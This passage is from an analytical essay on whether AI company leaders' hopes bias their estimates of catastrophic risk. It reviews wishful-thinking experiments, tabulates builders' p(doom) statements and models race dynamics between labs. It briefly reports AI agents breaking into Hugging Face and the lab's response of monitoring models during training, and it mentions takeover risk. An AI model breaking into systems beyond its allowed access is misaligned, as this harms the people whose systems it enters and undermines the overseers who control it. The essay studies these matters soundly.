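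The people in this theory don't know they are biased. They start with beliefs that are too hopeful, so they can still be wrong after revising them correctly as evidence arrives. A more recent psychology paper also argues that people can follow the rules of probability and still think wishfully. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, rechecked the paper's first three experiments and found the results robust, but they couldn't fully check the others because data and code were missing.

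In this theory, hope can make people too pessimistic about an outcome as well as too optimistic. In one example, identical investors face an asset with a 75% chance of paying off. The 78% who buy it believe the chance is 82%, and the 22% who bet against it believe the chance is 38%. Both groups err in the direction that favours their own bet. By the same reasoning, a person who has staked a career on warning about AI could overrate the danger.

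### Games of chance

In the first of these experiments, in 1951, Marks showed children packs of cards with known proportions of picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw it if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. The effect was much smaller in adults. When Irwin repeated the game with undergraduates in 1953, 61% expected to draw the marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points, averaged over all the packs.

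Krizan and Windschitl pooled studies in which researchers changed what people wanted and then asked them what they expected. They left out Marks's study of children, which found a far larger effect than any other.

| What people were asked for | Samples | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction, in games of chance | 12 | 841 | 2.26 times the odds of predicting it |
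| A probability or level of confidence, in games of chance | 9 | 286 | None (0.01 standard deviations) |
| A judgement of likelihood, in more natural settings | 5 | 409 | Small (0.20 standard deviations) |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% of people predicting the card. The effect was about as large when the experimenters paid for accuracy or stressed its importance (2.09) as when they didn't (2.31). It tended to be strongest when the two outcomes were equally likely, so that a wish can decide the guess. The small effect in natural settings is fragile, because about 19 unpublished studies with no effect would cancel it.

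When players could work out the odds from the pack, wanting an outcome changed which one they predicted but not the probability they gave. Wishful thinking might still affect a builder's p(doom), even though it is a probability, because nobody can work out the odds for AGI that way.

People may also state unbiased odds but act as if the odds were more favourable. In a 1966 experiment by Irwin and Snodgrass, 62% of participants placed larger bets on cards they wanted to draw than on cards they didn't, and 22.5% did the opposite. A 1968 betting experiment found no significant effect. If the first result is right, a builder could sincerely estimate a 25% risk of catastrophe and still make decisions that suit a lower figure.

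Vosgerau (2010) argued in *How prevalent is wishful thinking* that people with something at stake misread their own arousal, which can make the probabilities they state too optimistic or too pessimistic. De Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce the supporting results, and their pooled analysis favoured no effect.

### Uncertain evidence

Wishes can affect judgement more when the evidence is unclear. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. Half were "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and the rest were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. Both groups saw the same charts and received a bonus for accurate predictions.

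The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', about 4% of the possible range. This figure leaves out 13 students who admitted to shading their answers, and including them lowers it to £390. The gap was £635 for the charts students found harder to predict and £269 for the easier ones. More confident students were more biased.

Mayraz varied the maximum bonus for accuracy to test Brunnermeier and Parker's theory. If people weigh the pleasure of a belief against the losses it causes, as the theory holds, a bonus five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. The bias was £298 with a £1 bonus, so it should have been about £60 with a £5 bonus, but it was £645. The increase may be chance, but the data clearly rule out a fall that large. Mayraz concluded that wishful thinking is a flaw in how people form beliefs rather than a trade-off they make, and that it could persist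 even when mistakes have serious consequences.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2022 study by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez did not replicate the original result and found apparent pessimism instead.

Outside the laboratory, Massey (2011) paid fans of American football for accurate predictions in each week of the 2008 season. The fans were as overoptimistic about their own teams after four months as after four weeks, despite seeing the results every week. By comparing predictions across fans and matches, Massey found that the wish to win contributed to this optimism. Engelmann and colleagues report that in a related study even $50 for accuracy did not correct fans' expectations.

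### Fear as a stronger motive than hope

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had found little because nearly all of them offered people something to gain, so they used threats instead. Participants briefly saw one of two patterns, for example stripes tilted to the left or right, and had to say which it was. One pattern brought a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money, whatever the participant answered. People who prefer to believe they are safe should therefore be worse at recognising the threatening pattern.

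| Task and threat | People | Bonus for a correct answer | Drop in accuracy for the threatening pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted stripes, electric shock | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points |
| Tilted stripes, loss of money | 221 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 points |
| Eight sets of stripes in a row, loss of money | 426 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 points |
| Mostly red or mostly blue dots, loss of money | 407 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 points |

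Participants' average accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. The gap was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking.

Larger bonuses did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments. In the dot task, where people could take up to 40 seconds and count the dots, the larger bonus reduced the bias among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Larger bonuses seem to reduce the bias only when extra effort can make the evidence clearer.

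In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of payment either as a loss or as a gain. Participants showed wishful thinking when they stood to lose money and slight pessimism when they stood to gain it.

This matters for builders because their hopes and fears are hard to separate. The cures Amodei describes and Bostrom's centuries of youth are gains, but they are also escapes from illness and death, which most people dread. If dread distorts judgement more than hope does, fear of ageing could make builders overrate the chance that AGI will cure it. Fear of extinction could also make them underrate the danger of building AGI, even if they have no wish to live for centuries, and both errors would favour building it.

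### Evidence that can't be checked soon

Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their hopes about the future when they know they will find out whether they were right, and when they fear disappointment. An experiment by Drobner (2022) supports this. Participants estimated how well they had done compared with others and were paid for accuracy. Those who expected to find out soon how they had really done treated good and bad news alike, while the rest gave good news too much weight. Batmanov and Grigoryeva reran the analysis and reproduced all of Drobner's results.

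Drobner's participants were protecting their pride rather than hoping to live longer, and other experiments on pride have given mixed results. Still, p(doom) is an especially hard estimate to check quickly. The answer may be decades away, and a builder whose estimate was disastrously low would not live to find out.

*Wishful Thinking* (Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, 2011) comes closest to studying people who have already chosen a course and must judge conflicting research about it. The 36 participants expected to have children and thought home care was better for children than day care, but half planned to use day care. Everyone read about two invented studies, one favouring each kind of care. The paper mentions no payment for accuracy.

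On a scale where 9 meant home care was far superior to day care and 5 meant the two were equal, ratings fell from 7.72 to 4.89 among those who planned to use day care, but only from 7.89 to 7.17 among those who planned to use home care. Those who planned to use day care also rated a study's method more highly when its result favoured day care.

Moving to the middle of the scale is not irrational after reading one study on each side, and the group that barely moved may have been more stubborn. The different ratings given to the same method are better evidence of bias. But the researchers did not assign the plans at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment also had only 36 people and needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of its effect.

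This experiment suggests that builders who plan to launch will look harder for flaws in an alarming alignment study than in a reassuring one.

### Benefits that make a danger look smaller

Hope can also affect a judgement of risk through a general liking for a technology. Riskier technologies often bring greater benefits, because people rarely tolerate a dangerous technology that does them no good, yet people usually judge riskier technologies to be less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling about the technology. If they like it, they rate its benefits high and its risks low.

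In one experiment, when participants had to answer quickly, and so had less time to analyse, the inverse relationship between their judgements of risk and benefit became stronger. In another, telling people that a technology had large benefits made them judge it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Information about risk also changed judgements of benefit.

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the work in two larger studies covering three technologies and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risks and benefits. The original correlation was −0.74, with a wide plausible range, from −0.92 to −0.30. Unlike in the original work, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier.

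If builders judge AI this way, years of thinking about cures could lower their p(doom) and raise the *G* they expect, both of which would make building look better. This is a poor way to judge AGI, because the abilities that would let it cure ageing are largely the same ones that would make it dangerous. A builder who becomes more confident that AI can do a century of biology in ten years has some reason to raise their p(doom).

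People can have this bias without a personal stake. A young engineer who loves the technology and doesn't care about living past 80 could underrate its dangers just as much as an ageing founder. The same bias could lead critics who dislike AI companies to underrate what AI might do for the sick.

### Seriously ill patients

Real patients face choices like the one in Bostrom's surgery comparison, with far more at stake than a few pounds. Some misjudge their chances, while others know the odds and prefer to gamble.

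Jane Weeks and colleagues (1998), in *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences*, studied 917 people in hospital with advanced lung or colon cancer. They asked the patients and their doctors how likely each patient was to live another six months, then followed what happened. The doctors were fairly accurate and the patients were too optimistic. Patients who expected to live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of preferring life-extending treatment to comfort care, compared with patients who saw at least a 10% chance of dying sooner. Those who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to receive aggressive care, but no more likely to be alive after six months once the researchers had allowed for how ill they were.

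In this study, the researchers could call the patients' optimism an error because they compared it with actual survival. They also asked separately about treatment and found that patients with different beliefs made different choices. This suggests that some patients would have chosen comfort care if they had known their odds, although patients determined to fight the disease may also have convinced themselves that their odds were better than they were.

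In *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (2012), Weeks and colleagues studied 1,193 patients who had received chemotherapy for newly diagnosed lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can lengthen life and ease symptoms at that stage, but it is very unlikely to cure the cancer. Among the patients, 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not report understanding that a cure was very unlikely. Patients who rated communication with their doctor most highly were more likely to be mistaken. Wishful thinking may not be the whole explanation, since some doctors may have avoided saying plainly that the cancer was incurable.

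Engelmann and colleagues cite similar research on Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, showing that people at risk are optimistic before being tested and reluctant to take the test. They caution that nobody varied these people's reasons for being hopeful, so the research can't establish that a wish to feel better caused the optimism.

In *How Cancer Patients Value Hope* (2012), Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues asked people with cancer to choose between a "safe bet", with a fairly predictable length of survival, and a "hopeful gamble", with similar average survival but a chance of living much longer. Of those surveyed, 77% preferred the gamble. The researchers described the outcomes of both options, so misjudging the odds can't easily explain this preference.

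This result fits poorly with Bostrom's treatment of risk aversion. Two certain years of life and an even chance of four years or none both average two years. On Bostrom's curve with a γ of 0.26, a person would want about a 60% chance of the four years before taking the gamble. Anyone who takes it at 50% has a γ of zero or less. Most of the patients chose as though each extra year was worth more than the one before.

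The patients' preference for the gamble may be specific to people with little time left. Someone expecting to die within a year or two may care most about living to see a daughter's wedding, which the safe bet rules out. A healthy person has much more to lose, and Bostrom expects few people to accept his coin flip. Most builders are healthy and middle-aged, so the patients' choices are a poor guide to their γ, though they may be a better guide for a builder who is old or seriously ill. The patients were also answering a survey, and people may take more risks in a survey than in a clinic.

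In *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research* (2003), Sam Horng and Christine Grady distinguish error from hope. Suppose that 5 in 100 participants in an early drug trial improve. A patient who thinks that 50 will improve has made what they call a therapeutic misestimation. A patient who knows that the figure is 5 and hopes to be among them is showing therapeutic optimism. Horng and Grady think such optimism is compatible with informed consent, while a misestimation may undermine consent, depending on how much it affects the decision. They separate both from the mistaken belief that a trial exists to treat its participants rather than to learn something.

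The same distinction applies to a builder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and hopes it won't happen. If 25% is a fair reading of the evidence, the hope is not a mistake. But unlike the patient in the trial, most of the people a builder puts at risk have not consented to it.

### What carries over to builders

Expertise protects some people from these errors. Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and people who set betting odds make very accurate predictions, and Weeks's doctors judged survival well. But weather forecasters see the next day's weather and cancer doctors see many patients die, while nobody has seen a superintelligence go well or badly. The doctors also did not have the disease, and a builder who wants AGI to save his own life is closer to a doctor who is also the patient. In one study, even professional investment managers tended to expect the outcomes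 they preferred, though the reasons could be the same as for Roosevelt's voters.

The experiments with larger bonuses suggest that large stakes do not automatically remove the bias, but large stakes do give people a reason to seek better information. Mayraz expected this to reduce wishful thinking as a side effect, and the dot task supports him. AI companies can afford a great deal of safety research, but its effect on builders' judgement depends on whether the results are as clear as a count of dots or as open to interpretation as a price chart. Mayraz suggested checking whether well-informed experts still disagree, since disagreement leaves room for wishful thinking. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

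Builders also have some control over the outcome, which participants in these experiments did not. Krizan and Windschitl excluded such cases because people who want an outcome may work for it and so make it more likely. A builder who dreads catastrophe may spend more on safety, and would then be right to give a lower p(doom) than an outsider judging the average company. We can't tell from the laboratory results how much of a builder's optimism comes from effort and how much from an inflated sense of control.

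The average laboratory effect is modest. In Engelmann's first four experiments, the gap between threatening and harmless patterns was 8.3 points, so the shift from a neutral judgement would be about four points. If that shift carried over directly to builders and the evidence supported a 25% risk, it would change the decisions only of those whose break-even risk is between about 21% and 25%. It would make no difference to someone whose break-even risk is 97%, who would build anyway, or to someone who would accept no more than 2%. Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effects vary too much between settings to predict particular cases.

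Engelmann and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between participants' wishful thinking in the two halves of an experiment, so some people are consistently more prone to it than others. Some participants showed the opposite tendency. If founding an AI company appeals most to people who readily believe things will turn out well, the bias among founders could be much larger than average, though nobody appears to have measured it.

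Almost all of these studies concern risks to the person making the judgement. One exception, which Engelmann and colleagues cite, is research on whether people went to coffee shops during the COVID-19 pandemic. People deciding whether to go misjudged the risk of infection to others in a convenient direction, but did not distort the risk to themselves. The likely motive was social, a wish to think well of themselves while doing as they pleased. A builder could similarly underrate the danger of AGI without any hope of a longer life, because it is easier to continue if one believes that other people are safe.

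## Telling different values from distorted estimates

Suppose the heads of three AI companies are all building AGI, and all say it has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

Leader A reads the evidence fairly, estimates a 10% risk of catastrophe and would accept up to 60%. Leader B would accept up to 15%. B's evidence supports an estimate of 25%, but B badly wants AGI to go well, and that hope has lowered the estimate to 10%. Leader C would accept only 5%, but builds AGI anyway because C expects rivals to build it regardless.

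| Leader | Stated risk | Risk the evidence supports | Highest acceptable risk | What would make the leader stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 60% | Evidence of a risk above 60% |
| B | 10% | 25% | 15% | An estimate that hope has not distorted |
| C | 10% | 10% | 5% | Proof that rivals will stop too |

Hope has lowered B's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9), five points below the 15% at which B would stop. If hope keeps B's odds at a third of what the evidence supports, B's estimate won't reach 15% until the evidence supports about 35%. Correcting the bias would make B stop today, without any new evidence.

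### If others will build it anyway

C's reasoning is common among builders, and the break-even rule can show when it works. For someone with a break-even risk of *p\**, a launch at risk *p* is worth *p\** − *p*, counted in units of *G* + *L*. Say that C's launch would carry a risk of *p*₁. If C stops, rivals launch with probability *s*, at a risk of *p*₂. C should then build if

*p\** − *p*₁ > *s*(*p\** − *p*₂).

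When both risks are above *p\**, this becomes

*s* > (*p*₁ − *p\**)/(*p*₂ − *p\**).

Suppose C's limit is a 5% risk, and its own launch would carry a 10% risk and its rivals' launch 12%. C should then build only if the rivals are more than 71% likely to launch if C stops. If the rivals are careless and their launch would carry a 20% risk, this threshold falls to 33%. If their launch would carry the same 10% risk as C's, the threshold is 100%, and C should stop if there is any chance that stopping would prevent a launch. To justify building, C therefore also has to believe that the rivals' launch would be more dangerous than its own.

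The formula is too favorable to C in one respect, because it assumes that C's launch replaces the rivals' launch. If the rivals launch a few months later anyway, humanity runs both risks. C's presence in the race may also make the others hurry.

News that AI is riskier in general has little effect on C's decision. If both risks tripled, to 30% and 36%, the threshold would rise only from 71% to 81%, so a C who was 90% sure the rivals would go ahead would still carry on.

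American officials have given C some grounds for that confidence. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't. When an interviewer asked Vice President Vance in 2025 whether the government could step in to stop a dangerous AI, he said he didn't know, for the same reason. But some of the rivals are American. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, described a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the US government could bind both.

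If two leaders both reason like C, each is the rival the other fears, and both would rather that neither built AGI. A leader like C should therefore strongly want a binding agreement. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Altman told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon. C would behave this way, but this is weak evidence that Altman reasons like C. A and B might ask for the same thing, since a healthy person who hopes for a very long life also gains from a short delay.

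Asking when they would start again would be more revealing. C would wait until the risk fell below 5%. A and B already find the risk acceptable, so they would resume as soon as further delay stopped improving their own prospects. Amodei's proposal to slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows is consistent with C, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

### Builders' published estimates

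The next table gives dated statements by the four best-known builders, mostly from ControlAI's collection. The July 2023 figure comes from Fortune (2023). Altman's two answers come from TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) and 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese report on his Vanity Fair interview.

| Builder | Date | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|---|
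| Amodei | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI goes wrong |
| Amodei | October 2023 | 10% to 25% | A catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Musk | February 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation" |
| Musk | March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilate humanity, in 5 to 10 years |
| Altman | July 2026 | "Very low", no number or range | AI wipes out humanity |
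| Altman | October 2026 | Not zero | AI ends human civilisation |
| Hassabis | | Apparently no published figure | |

Hassabis said in February 2025 that it seems "insane" to claim there is nothing to worry about. In 2011, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%," a range that reflects how little anyone knew then.

Amodei's estimate has not fallen as Anthropic has grown. It should have fallen if a bigger stake in success made him see less danger. The three figures describe slightly different events, however, so the apparent rise may only be a change of wording.

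Altman's statements have moved the other way. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world", perhaps partly as a joke, and in January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". By July 2026 he was calling the odds "very low". B's estimates would change over time in roughly this way, but so would Altman's statements if he had learned something reassuring or, as the head of a company with investors and lawsuits, had become more careful in public. His October 2025 remark that superintelligence is still the greatest threat is consistent with low odds if the other threats are even less likely.

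High estimates of the danger are harder to explain by underestimation alone, because someone who is fooling himself ought to arrive at a more comfortable number than 25%. Suppose an unbiased estimate would be 40% and hope has lowered the builder's to 25%. He is still willing to go ahead at 25%, so the bias can't be the whole explanation. Either his limit is above 25%, as A's would be, or he thinks that stopping would change little, as C does. He may also have overrated the gain from AGI, which we can't rule out from his estimate of the danger.

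This reasoning works only if builders' public risk estimates are close to their private ones. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, said in 2024 that he actually put the risk above 50% but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. If builders also understate their estimates, their limits on acceptable risk must be higher than they look, or their faith in C's argument must be stronger. If they exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, their true estimates are lower and B becomes plausible again.

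Hinton's estimate was back at 10% to 20% in August 2026, and he told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Someone who estimates 10% could easily have said 25% on another day, so an outsider would struggle to call the lower figure a distortion.

The highest recent estimate from anyone with formal power over an AI company is Paul Christiano's. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. In November he said there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. He thought building AI as fast as possible would make the chance of a takeover roughly 50 percent. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, argues that his position at the company undermines his warning.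 That seems too quick, because someone who expects the race to happen anyway, and thinks care could make it much less deadly, has an excellent reason to sit on a safety committee. Christiano is an unusually clear case of C's reasoning, although he doesn't run the company.

### Do builders state a limit?

A and C give the same estimate, so only their limits can distinguish them. Aaronson, who gave 2% while working at OpenAI, is one of the few people who have published a limit. None of the four chief executives seems to have published one.

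Altman has come closest to describing a trade between AI's benefits and its harms. He said on a Politico podcast that the world should "accept bounded risks" but not "the really catastrophic risk", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*. He would refuse a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams if it meant severely restricting access to AI, because he expects people to do far more good with it than harm. He says there is no such trade for catastrophe. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports him saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stop development altogether if he had to.

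Taken literally, a limit of zero and a risk above zero would mean stopping now. Altman probably means that the gamble lies in some future model that OpenAI can still decline to build. That fits his remark, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, a convincing argument that people can monitor and control it. OpenAI has followed something like this rule by pausing training runs and holding back a model called Astra 6.1 because it failed the company's safety standards.

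Those pauses are better evidence than any interview, since they slow the company down in a race. But outsiders don't know how much risk a case can leave and still count as "credible". A case that leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe might satisfy C, and one that leaves 14% would satisfy B. 赵 reports that Altman wants the political process, rather than the companies alone, to decide how much risk is acceptable. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of consent, and it also lets him avoid naming a number.

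Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set a stricter standard in April 2024: "Until we can prove unequivocally that it is [safe], we shouldn't be inventing it." Nobody can currently prove that about a superintelligence, so his standard implies that the acceptable risk is close to zero.

A builder's silence about their risk limit doesn't show whether they are A, B or C. A would be foolish to announce a willingness to take a 60% risk with everyone's lives. B could honestly state a limit of 15% and would seem to be well within it. C has the most to gain from publishing a limit, because it would make an offer to stop more believable.

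### Changing the hope without changing the evidence

A better test would check whether a builder's p(doom) changes when his personal stake changes and the evidence about AI doesn't. If people who hope for a very long life differ from others only in their values, they should accept more risk, but their p(doom) should be no lower. If hope biases their estimates, their p(doom) should be lower too.

Nobody appears to have compared builders' risk estimates by age, children or hopes for longevity, and there are only a handful of public cases. Amodei has predicted lifespans of 150 and Musk thinks people shouldn't try to live for a very long time, yet their risk estimates are almost the same. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei has also said that his father's death drives both his urgency about AI and his warnings about its dangers.

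Even with a large survey, it would be hard to separate cause from effect. It would be more useful to ask the same builders every six months for their p(doom) and how soon they want AGI, and see how their answers change when one of them falls ill or has a child. A cancer diagnosis is not evidence about whether AI is controllable. If a builder with cancer wants AGI sooner but still puts p(doom) at 25%, his preferences have changed. If his estimate drops to 15%, hope has probably distorted it. A new child should lower the acceptable risk for anyone who cares about the child's future, and if p(doom) rises as well, fear may be distorting the estimate.

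Effective anti-ageing medicine, which should make selfish builders more patient, would help to tell the three leaders apart. Suppose A's risk limit is 60% because A has 40 years left and expects 100 after a successful launch (1 − 40/100). If a new drug gave A 92 years without AGI, the limit would fall to 8%, below A's risk estimate of 10%. A would then stop, even though that estimate had not changed. B's limit might fall for the same reason, and B's estimate should drift back towards 25% as the need to believe in AGI faded. C might not change at all, since the rivals would still be there.

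No such drug exists, but interviewers could ask builders the question hypothetically, and might learn something from those who had never considered it. They could also watch what builders say after an encouraging trial, provided AI didn't produce the treatment, since a treatment produced by AI would also be news about AI.

Builders who fund longevity research that doesn't depend on AGI, as Altman does, are acting as someone with A's preferences should, since a few extra years of life make it easier to wait for AGI. But B would have the same reason to fund it. The investment shows that a builder really wants to live longer, but not whether that wish has distorted their estimates.

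### Scrutiny of bad news

The laboratory experiments suggest that people look harder for flaws in unwelcome results. A company's staff could do this without cheating. Suppose a safety test catches an unsafe model 80% of the time. If staff always accept the first result, an unsafe model passes 20% of the time. If they accept a pass at once but repeat every failed test and go by the second result, it passes 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). Rerunning failed tests is sensible, but the harm comes from not rerunning passed tests as well.

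Outsiders can't tell from press releases whether a lab scrutinises alarming results more than reassuring ones. OpenAI did respond when its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. It paused training for two weeks and has since started monitoring models during training as well as testing them afterwards. Altman later called the incident the company's biggest single wake-up call. But the incident was too public to explain away, and bias mostly affects how people interpret ambiguous results. The outside evaluators who now have employee-like access to Anthropic could check for it by counting how often staff repeated or reanalysed tests after alarming results and after reassuring ones.

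### What people disagree about when they argue about AI risk

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much of the public argument about AI concerns values. They used language models to analyze 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, breaking down what each guest said about AI's risks into a conclusion and the premises behind it. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. The models also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated.

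For existential risk, the researchers paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models found a real contradiction in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. For each contradiction, they looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
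|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining few percent. Guests therefore disagreed mostly about what AI will do and why, and less about values than their frequent mentions of values would suggest. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks that people can manage the risks as AI gradually improves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence indefinitely is impossible, and puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become powerful and whether people could recover from a failure.

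The method can detect disagreements about values. They made up about a third of the disagreements when guests argued about AI companions, though far fewer guests took part in that debate. Koçak and colleagues also cite a separate project in which opposing experts debated AI risk for months and barely converged. That project also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes.

However, two human reviewers checked only how well the models extracted the arguments, and they raised no objection to 196 of 200. The researchers also say they studied what guests expressed, which may differ from the guests' private reasoning.

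A bigger difficulty in applying the result to builders is that the study compares people who think AI is dangerous with people who think it isn't, whereas A and C agree about the danger and differ over whether a 10% risk is worth taking. The study would count that as a disagreement only if one of them said so on the podcast. A would presumably call extinction unacceptable too. So although the 11% is good evidence that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in their estimates, it is poor evidence that builders have the same limits on acceptable risk as everyone else.

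It also doesn't show that the estimates are unbiased. Wishful thinking most affects judgements like forecasts and causal claims about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Two people can argue only about forecasts even though their different hopes led them to those forecasts.

### How a wish and an estimate mix

A strong preference can produce a biased estimate, as Brunnermeier and Parker's theory predicts, and outsiders then see only the decision to build.

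A mistaken estimate can also turn into a value. Suppose an independent panel persuades B that the real risk is 25%. B could stop, or could sincerely say that a cure for ageing was always worth a 30% risk. Nothing about the cure has changed, but B now justifies continuing with a value that evidence about the risk can't correct. Koçak and colleagues worry that public disputes that are now about forecasts could similarly harden into conflicts of identity and values.

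Builders can guard against this by writing down their limit on acceptable risk in advance. If B had published 15% in January, a change to 30% in June would be obvious. Builders could still change their limits for good reasons, such as learning that AGI would save more lives than they had thought, but they would have to explain the change.

Wishful thinking can distort C's position too. C has to estimate how likely rivals are to launch, and a high estimate is convenient for somebody who would love to build AGI. If an unbiased estimate is 50% and C has inflated it to 90%, C crosses the 71% threshold without underrating the danger.

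### Who can be persuaded, and by what

Evidence about the danger can change B's mind, especially if B has agreed beforehand to trust the people who provide it. Evidence that AGI would not bring a much longer life could persuade A by reducing the gain A expects. If A is right about the benefits, only an argument about values could persuade A. If that fails, others can only overrule A, by law or through whoever controls the company.

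C needs an agreement that rivals can't secretly break, not better evidence about AI or different values. The voluntary standards that AI companies signed at the White House in late September 2026 don't provide that, and Altman called them a good start but far from enough. An offer of a verified halt would also help test whether a builder is C. If he refused it after years of saying that only the competition kept him going, he would have shown that he wasn't.

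A government doesn't have to know which kind of leader it is dealing with, because a limit enforced on every company would bind all three. It would have to set the limit without a reliable way to measure the risk. American officials have so far given the same reason as C for not trying, which is that they expect China to carry on.
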